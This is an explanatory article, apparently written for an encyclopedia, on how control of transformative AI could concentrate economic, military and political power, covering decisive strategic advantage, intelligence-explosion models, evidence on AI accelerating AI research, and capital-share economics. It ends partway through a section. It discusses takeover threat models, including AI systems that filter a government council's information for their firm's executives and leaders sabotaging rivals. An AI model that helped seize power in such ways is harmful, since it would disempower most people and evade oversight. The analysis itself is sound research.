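# Concentration of economic and military power through control of transformative AI, and safeguards for sharing its benefits

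## What are transformative AI and decisive advantage?

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that whoever controls the most capable AI systems could gain economic, military or political power that no one else can check. Those in control might be a company, a government, or a handful of people inside one of them. Proposed safeguards range from profit-sharing pledges by AI companies to public ownership and agreements between states. Most rely on promises, which offer little protection once the party that made them is strong enough to break them without consequence.

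### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation that adopted it in 2016 to describe the kind of AI its funding focused on. The organisation meant the comparison literally. One of its staff charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The term "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a far smaller change.

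Transformative AI is defined by its effects. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) are instead defined by what a system can do. No laboratory test could therefore settle whether a system is transformative. A system might qualify while still being worse than people at many things, for instance by doing all the work of scientists in developing some new technology.

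The threshold for calling AI transformative is vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of AI surveillance that might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent. According to the paper, this would fall far short of an industrial revolution, and whether it happens depends more on politics than on technology. AI could therefore concentrate power without being transformative.

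A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its day. Its main physical input is compute, the chips and data centre capacity used to train and run AI. Many developers keep their best models on servers they control and sell access, which lets them cut off a customer or alter the product. With an open-weight model, anyone may download and run the trained parameters (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), and the developer cannot recall the copies. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, so that AI speeds up its own improvement. If each improvement speeds up the next and progress accelerates rapidly, the result is an intelligence explosion, which could turn a small lead into a very large one.

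### Power and the levels at which it concentrates

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber: power is an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. Economic power comes from control over what other people need to buy or earn. For example, the only supplier of a service that hospitals and ministries depend on can dictate terms to both. Military power is the ability to use or threaten force. Political power is the authority to make and enforce rules, including by writing laws, commanding the police and appointing judges. An actor with one kind of power can use it to gain the others, though this is rarely straightforward.

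Stead and Hobbs count concentration of power as extreme only when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire great power, they use it to disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. Separating these steps is useful because evidence for one is often presented as evidence for all three. For example, a company that grows very rich has acquired power, but it may never use that power against anyone, and a court or a competitor may take it away ten years later.

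Power can also concentrate at different levels. One country can pull ahead of others, one company can pull ahead of others, and a few people can take control within a country or company. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario that combines all three. By 2035, the American economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated. Two AI firms that together control 60% of US AI compute have merged. The firms' executives then steer the government's AI council through the systems that draft its proposals and filter its information, although one of the firms initially held only three of the nine seats.

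A safeguard that helps at one level can do harm at another. Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a chief executive to seize power, but 80,000 Hours warns that the same oversight could make it easier for officials to do so. No government today makes all of humanity's important decisions, so even the leaders of a successful coup in a powerful state would be far from controlling the world, unless that state also had a commanding lead in AI.

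### Decisive strategic advantage

The standard term for such a lead is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as a lead, in technology and any other relevant advantages, big enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the rivals of the time. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes, weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now, and domination may be much harder than destruction. A state with a large nuclear arsenal can devastate its enemies, but it cannot rule them if they can retaliate. A would-be ruler needs protection from the weapons its rivals have and perhaps from those they might build later.

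*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom writes that this agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but his examples also include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another.

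A decisive strategic advantage is a capability that its holder could use to create a singleton by stopping everyone else from catching up. A singleton is an arrangement that states could also create by agreement, with none of them ahead. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he called the question open. In a world of many states, others can overtake or invade a ruinous regime, and its people can leave. He also saw that a bad singleton would remove these remedies, because there would be no independent states outside it.

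A firm with 60% of the world's AI sales would have economic power, since it could raise prices and refuse customers, but that alone would not give it a decisive strategic advantage. Customers could turn to its competitors, and the government of the country where it keeps its data centres could tax it, break it up or seize it. Nvidia, the American chip designer, has an even larger share of its own market, with 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026 according to Stead and Hobbs, but the US government still decides which of those chips it may sell to China.

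In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start plundering the world unpunished. Even if a project with a budget of $1 billion became 10,000 times as productive, its yearly output would be worth $10 trillion, only about 8% of world output in 2026. Another reader replied that a project need not outproduce the world, because it could aim its effort at a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

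That reply does not show that the firm with 60% of sales has a decisive advantage, but it suggests that sales are the wrong measure. A company that sold nothing and kept a far better system than anyone else's for its own use could be closer to a decisive advantage than the market leader.

A state that could disarm every rival immediately but chooses not to still has a decisive strategic advantage, provided it could also stop them from rearming, because the term refers to what the holder could do. There is no singleton, since other governments still tax their own citizens and control their own territory. But the unused weapons still give the state power, because any rival that knows about them will take them into account when bargaining. That rival will also have to trust that the state's restraint survives its next change of leader.

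The usual precedent is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay on an AI forecast, treats the monopoly as a winning advantage that Americans declined to use, even though the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947. It is doubtful that the advantage was decisive. A commenter on Grace's post noted that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that American bombers would have had to get past strong air defences. Because the Americans may never have held a decisive advantage, the episode is weak evidence that those who hold one restrain themselves. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to do so.

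There are also reasons to doubt that restraint would carry over to AI. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom argued that many of the things that hold people back would not apply to an artificial system. For example, people are wary of betting everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might not be. Human leaders might also find superintelligence more tempting to use than the atomic bomb. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that superintelligence could allow regime change without bloodshed, whereas the bomb offered only mass killing.

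### How concentrated power is now

Nobody is near that position in the world economy today. The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, with slightly over 25% of world output in 2026. That share is based on a forecast of $32.1 trillion for the United States from the forecasting firm FocusEconomics and a world total of $126.3 trillion from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). It is slightly higher than 80,000 Hours allows for in saying that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, China's economy is $11.7 trillion larger than that of the United States, according to Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026). On that basis, China has about a fifth of the world total and the United States about a seventh.

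The claim about companies is true by a wide margin. 80,000 Hours uses Walmart's revenue of $680 billion, which is about 0.5% of world output in 2026. A company would need almost $1.3 trillion in revenue to reach 1%. Even this comparison overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the full price of goods it bought from other firms, while output counts only the value each firm adds.

Control of AI itself is far more concentrated. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. The hardware is even more concentrated. Besides Nvidia's share of chip sales, Stead and Hobbs report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and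 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Yet no single company controls the whole supply chain. Nvidia needs TSMC to make its chips, and both need the data centre owners to buy them.

### Sharing benefits and sharing control

Towards the end of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group post, summarises the case for agreeing on the principle early, which is that nobody yet knows who will come out ahead. A reader of the post objected that everyone would favour the principle beforehand, but whoever gained the lead would then be unlikely to share, especially with competitors or enemies. The reader's only hope was to entangle the parties' work so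 early and so thoroughly that none of them could cheat.

The principle still spread. Some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 short statements that grew out of a conference in California. The list names nobody to enforce them. Its last statement repeats Bostrom's principle almost word for word and adds that superintelligence should not benefit just "one state or organization". OpenAI adopted similar language in its Charter a year later.

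The Asilomar AI Principles include two different aims. Principle 15 calls for broad sharing of the prosperity that AI creates. Under Principle 17, the power that comes with control of advanced AI should respect and improve the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. Principle 14 combines both aims in its statement that AI should "benefit and empower" as many people as possible. The researcher Cullen O'Keefe separated them in a talk on the Windfall Clause, a proposed binding promise by AI firms to give away part of any extremely large future profits. He said his project dealt with the benefits of AI and left open who should control AGI, a question he thought well worth pursuing.

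Sharing the benefits of AI is different from sharing control of it. For example, a company could send every person on Earth a generous monthly payment while its chief executive alone decided what its AI systems did. 80,000 Hours accepts that people in such a world might live better than the richest do today, if the powerful chose to allow it. But they would have no sure way to keep the payments coming, because they would lack the share of control that would let them vote themselves a share of the benefits.

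Sharing control also has drawbacks, which depend on what people share. A public vote on what one AI project may do does not give anyone else a copy of its systems. Giving copies to many parties spreads any dangerous abilities the systems have, which could include helping someone build a biological weapon.

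## Could the first developer to automate AI research leave its rivals behind?

Today's leading AI developers are rarely more than a few months apart. One of them might still pull far ahead, because AI research is becoming work that AI can do. The first developer to automate it would have AI researchers that improve whenever its models do, while its rivals still relied on people. The size of its lead would depend on how much each advance in AI speeds up the next, and on how quickly rivals could copy what the leader had learned.

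### The feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, divides the loop into three stages. A more capable model does more research work. That work combines with compute for experiments to increase the total research effort. The extra effort produces a more capable model, which starts the loop again. The key question is whether each turn is faster than the last when the developer's stock of chips stays the same.

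In a simple model, A = R^r, where A is software efficiency (how much a developer's AI can do with a given amount of compute), R is all the research effort so far, and r measures the returns to research. If a developer doubles R, A doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2.

Once AI does the research, the effort added each month is proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. R therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to A/R, which equals R^(r − 1), and A grows at r times that rate. If r is above 1, the rate rises as research accumulates, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls, because good ideas become scarce faster than the AI workforce improves.

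| r | Growth in total research needed to double efficiency | Time each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | Twice as long as the one before |
| 1 | 2 times | The same as the one before |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 71% as long as the one before |

If the pattern in the bottom row continued indefinitely, efficiency would become infinite within a finite time, because the ever-shorter doubling times add up to a fixed total. But real software must have limits, and an accelerating loop would slow down as it approached them.

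Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from past data that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, which in its model means that r is above 1. It also estimated a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of progress at the old pace would be compressed into one year, and a 20% chance that ten years would be.

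The evidence for these odds is thin. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates r for computer vision, game-playing systems and language models, but the error range of each estimate includes values above and below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an EA Forum post, attributes the uncertainty to weak data and badly specified models. For instance, a count of one laboratory's staff omits what they learned from other people's papers. A commenter on *How quick and big* complained that half the inputs to one estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees, and worried that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence.

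The main objection to the model is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, research effort can be modelled as the square root of labour times compute. With compute fixed, a hundred times as much labour then yields only ten times as much effort, and r has to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs.

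In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. In their baseline model, labour could replace compute. In a version that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, adding one was of little use without adding the other. We therefore cannot determine from past data whether automated AI research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

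### What a time lag is worth

Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, four months behind. If capability doubles every four months, the rival always has half the leader's capability. If the doubling time falls to one month, capability doubles four times in those four months, so the rival has a sixteenth of the leader's. The rival has not slowed down and will still reach the leader's current capability in four months.

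The rival could make up the difference with more chips. If "capability" here means software efficiency, the rival would need twice as many chips as the leader in the first case and sixteen times as many in the second. A rich company or a government could realistically buy twice as many, but sixteen times as many is probably beyond anyone who does not already dominate the chip supply.

Whether the leader pulls away depends on the value of r. When r is 1, the rival's share of the leader's capability stays constant. When r is above 1, that share shrinks until the leader reaches some limit. When r is below 1, the rival catches up without doing anything special. If r is 0.5, for example, efficiency grows linearly. A rival that starts four months after the leader, with both starting from zero, has half the leader's efficiency eight months after the leader began and nine-tenths after 40 months.

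*How quick and big* also put the chance that at least three years' worth of progress would fit into four months at about 40%, and the chance for ten years' worth at about 10%. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A rival that had only GPT-3.5 could hardly compete with GPT-5.2 for customers or in research. But the gap would be temporary. Once the leader approached the limits of what software can do, the rival would reach the same point four months later, unless the leader had used the time to stop it.

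### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, looked for the loop at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

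According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and they saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year.

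Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling of overall progress implies roughly a tenfold boost to research labour. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. This gives some support to the compute objection, since a tenfold boost to labour has only doubled the pace of progress.

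The acceleration may instead have come from a change in training methods. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running discussion thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Nobody credited that jump to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic showed no such jump until late 2025, so it may have adopted the same technique later. METR's figures are consistent with this explanation, because the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the data include models from all developers. METR had evidence for its view that AI was the main cause, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that Anthropic sped up, but much less evidence about the cause.

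In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) that an unreleased model has reached 0.732.

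Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to a record of pretraining loss covering 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. At the new rate, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old rate.

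AI may not have caused the bend in the line. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the results of two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the pace should drop again when the backlog runs out. Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's own loss record in reply. The broader capability indices show no matching break, which METR tentatively attributes to differences in how well models use long outputs, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

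*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the experiment that bears most directly on the compute objection. It tested experimental taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Someone with good taste needs fewer experiments, so taste can partly make up for a shortage of chips. The test used eight open-ended problems in AI research, each with a budget of 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The model under test could only describe experiments. A separate coding agent, the same one throughout, wrote and ran the code, so the model's programming skill did not affect the result. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

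Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Other results from the same experiment are less dramatic. Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration in the quality of final results, regardless of the compute used; that measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout. None of the 540 final model submissions they classified had a component that was new to the literature, though neither did the human submissions. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four problems are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Frontier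 research is much closer to this last condition, because laboratories have no reliable score for their next idea. TasteVal also did not test the choice of which problems are worth solving. It shows AI reaching known kinds of results faster and with less compute, which helps a developer with limited chips, but it does not show whether AI can supply the new ideas that a long acceleration might need.

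### How soon full automation might come

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts sharply in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on it than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the authors now think this will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

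The group's methods give dates more than a year apart. Its main model, adjusted to fit METR's findings, has a median of February 2027, and the simpler extrapolations run from July 2027 to mid-2028. METR's report was also the largest influence on the new forecasts, so the forecasts add little independent support to the report. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as the group now thinks it has. The group says it does not know why the model was wrong.

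Others read the same evidence more cautiously. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without more compute. He still finds it plausible that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace, writing that it "could still go either way". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). The AI researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the same chance above 50% in a debate with Erdil (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

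To leave its rivals behind, the first developer to automate AI research would need both a strong feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up further AI research, and a head start that rivals cannot quickly copy. If the loop is weak and several developers automate their research within a few months of one another, they will all speed up together.

### How rivals catch up

Followers learn from the leader's research as well as their own, although the simple model assumes that each developer learns only from its own. Learning from the leader takes less work than discovering the same things themselves. Published papers spread ideas to everyone. Even a bare announcement that a method works saves rivals from trying others that don't. Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that no paper contains. They may bring less of it as research is automated, since fewer people will understand work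 that AI did.

In distillation, a follower sends a large number of questions to the leader's more capable model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This can transfer a lot of ability for much less than the leader spent developing it, but the follower still needs a decent model to start from, chips to train it, and access to the leader's model. The leader can limit distillation by blocking suspicious customers, or stop it entirely by not selling its best model.

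Rivals could steal the leader's technology even if the leader did not sell it. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the trained parameters, or weights. Unlike most thefts of technology, stealing the weights would give the thief the automated research staff as well as the product. How much research the thief could do with the stolen AI would depend on how many chips it had.

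Open-weight models legally give everyone a similar starting point, at whatever level their developers choose to release. Falling costs also help followers. If the price of training a model to a given standard fell tenfold in a year, a system that cost the leader $1 billion would cost a follower $100 million a year later. All of these routes bring a rival closer to where the leader was when the information leaked, so they work best when the leader is moving slowly. If the doubling time is one month, a recipe that takes four months to steal and use is four doublings out of date.

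### How leaders stay ahead

Secrecy slows copying by rivals. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki writes that OpenAI also hesitated to publish its loss record because it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Both companies shared data anyway, partly to support proposals for slowing the most dangerous research. Competitors learned how fast the two companies were moving but little about their methods.

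Keeping the best models in-house has a similar effect. It denies rivals the outputs they need for distillation, and it lets the developer use its strongest models for research before anyone else can. It also hides the size of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump. The acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models.

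Compute matters more as research becomes automated, because chips are then needed to run the researchers as well as their experiments. A company with few chips can hire clever people today, but it could not run many AI researchers. The American government therefore has some influence over the race through export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese use of overseas data centres.

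Some restricted chips reach China despite the export controls. The same digest cites a Bloomberg report that at least two data centres in China had installed Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which the United States had never approved for export there. The sites had links to Megaspeed, a company now on an American blacklist. Smuggling on this scale gives Chinese developers some very good chips, but smuggling enough to match the leader's whole stock would be much harder.

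### How far apart developers are now

Epoch AI's record of the highest-scoring models shows that the lead changed quickly. OpenAI's o3 overtook Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, 16 days after that model's release. OpenAI then led until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2 Pro. The longest delay in this period was the 103 days Google took to beat the score OpenAI had set with GPT-5 in August. The margins were small enough that the error ranges of consecutive leaders often overlapped.

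As nostalgebraist notes, Anthropic was not among the leaders in that period but later accelerated and moved to the front. This is some evidence against the idea that an early lead compounds, since OpenAI sped up first and dominated for a while, yet a competitor still caught up. But none of these companies had come close to fully automating its research, so the episode shows how leads behaved when the feedback loop between AI and AI research was weak.

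Chinese and open-weight models are still some months behind. Jaffe and Sherburn left three Chinese models, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, out of their trend for frontier models. These comparisons use release dates, so they understate the gap with the models American companies use internally. The gap in research capacity is probably even larger because of the difference in chips.

### How large a lead would matter

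A lag of three and a half months, about the longest in Epoch AI's record, represented three and a half months of progress at the old pace. If the leader now moves twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the same lag represents seven months of progress at the old pace. That lead is a strong commercial advantage, but a rival can overcome it with more chips or one good idea. The leader would have to move about ten times as fast as the old pace for the lag to represent three years of progress. If compute capped progress at five times the old pace, the lag would represent about a year and a half.

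A developer with a twelve-month lead would need much less acceleration to leave its rivals behind. At three times the old pace, those twelve months would bring three years' worth of progress. No American laboratory seems to have such a lead over the others. The United States might gain one over China if chip controls and security both held, so a lasting gap is easier to imagine between countries than between companies in the same city.

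Even three years' worth of progress would not automatically give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. In calendar time, the leader would still have only a few months before its rival reached the same systems, and factories, laws and armies change more slowly than software. A short lead would matter most if the leader could use that time to extend it, for example by buying up the chip supply or sabotaging the rival's data centres. Otherwise, the lead would have to last long enough for the leader to turn better software into wealth or force.

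## How could control of AI labour become economic dominance?

A developer with a lead in AI has, in effect, a workforce that it can copy as often as its chips allow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described two ways such a technology could increase inequality. It could shift income from workers to owners of capital across the economy, and bring the innovator profits that competitors cannot erode. The second could make one company or country dominant even if wages never fell, whereas the first would enrich everyone who owns shares without making any one company dominant.

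### How income could move from workers to owners

The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. In rich countries it has historically been between 20% and 40%, according to Trammell and Patel in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. An AI system is not paid a wage, so whatever customers pay for its work goes to the owners of the system and its chips. Each job that passes from a person to AI therefore moves income from wages to capital.

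Whether wages also fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily employers swap one input for another when relative prices change. If human labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to AI and employers respond by using 2% more AI relative to human labour, σ is 2.

In a simple model, output is Y = K^(1/3) × N^(2/3). K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and N is the combined labour of people (L) and AI (M). They combine as N = (L^θ + M^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ measures how easily people and AI can replace each other. If they are interchangeable, σ is infinite and N is L + M.

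In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. With a fixed number of people, this makes the wage proportional to K^(1/3) × N^(1/σ − 1/3). More AI labour raises the wage if σ is below 3 and lowers it if σ is above 3. It reduces workers' share of income whenever σ is above 1.

The table shows what happens if AI labour starts equal to human labour and then grows a hundredfold, while ordinary capital stays the same. Workers begin with 33% of all income in every row.

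| σ between people and AI | New wage as a multiple of the old one | Workers' new share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 66% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 1% |
| Infinite (interchangeable) | 0.3 | 0.7% |

When σ is 2, wages rise by about 80%, but workers' share of income falls from a third to 6%. Trammell and Ho (2026) likewise warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that capital's share of income may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain.

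The wage falls in the bottom two rows may not last. They happen because a much larger workforce has to share the same buildings and machines, which gives investors a reason to build more. If ordinary capital grew in proportion to N, the wage in the last row would return to its old level, while total output would be about 50 times higher. Wages could stay low if people had to compete with AI for something in fixed supply, such as land.

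The economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools, such as hammers, are of little use without extra workers, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Full automation would remove this limit on concentration, because robots could use the extra capital in place of workers.

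The gains would then go to whoever owned the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly ordinary homes, which would gain little from automation. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) argue that automation benefits owners of capital as well as highly skilled workers.

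In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it would approach 100%. As long as people can still earn something, their share vanishes only if capital grows faster than labour forever. For that to happen, an additional machine must always earn more than the return savers demand plus its loss in value. If savers want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete, the return must stay above 33% a year however many machines already exist. Otherwise investment levels off, perhaps with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

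That hurdle is probably too high. AI hardware loses value quickly because the same money buys much better hardware a year later, which also raises the return on new investment. But Albrecht is right that we can infer from easy substitution only which way the capital share will move, not where it will stop. Where it stops may matter less for the concentration of power than for economic theory. A capital share of 75% would be almost twice the top of the historical range, and most of that income would go to people who are already rich.

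Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates about AI often leave key assumptions unstated. One assumption here is that governments will keep enforcing today's property rights when most people own very little.

### How one company could capture the gains

A company would gain power over the others only if it could keep charging far more than its costs. A higher capital share would not by itself give it that power.

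Economies of scale could help turn control of AI labour into economic dominance. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 to run per unit of work. A company that sells 10 billion units has an average cost of $2 per unit, while a company that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of $11. At a price of $3, the large company makes $10 billion, enough to train its next model, and the small one loses $8 billion. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Jai Vipra found significant economies of scale in AI, as well as economies of scope, because one model can serve many markets. They worried that a single firm could come to dominate the market, and that companies controlling several stages of production, such as cloud computing and models, could use one to gain an advantage in another.

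They also found fierce competition among the leading developers. Once two companies have trained equally good models, each can win customers by undercutting the other, until the price is close to the $1 it costs to run the model. Neither then recovers the $10 billion it spent on training. High training costs can therefore limit a market to a few companies without making any of them very profitable. To earn lasting profits, a company needs a model that rivals cannot match, or control of something they need.

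Competition between AI companies also affects who gains when their AI is used abroad. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a scenario in which German workers follow instructions from American AI to build robots in existing German factories. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. If several companies were competing, the German companies might keep most of the gains.

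Prices so far suggest strong competition. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Falling prices help customers but are only weak evidence about profits, because running the models has become cheaper too. The newest models may also stay expensive while older abilities become almost free.

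Forethought also considers whether one company could produce more than the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then most of the world's physical capital, before a rival caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it with nine months left, it would have to double its stock every month to overtake everyone else, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months, less than half a percent of everyone else's total. Forethought has since said that the more relevant starting point is AI at the end of a software intelligence explosion, which might expand industry faster. It still considers the scenario plausible but unlikely, partly because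 the government would have strong reasons to intervene.

If a government taxed away most of such a company's profits, the owners would lose much of their economic power, but its country could still dominate other countries economically.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

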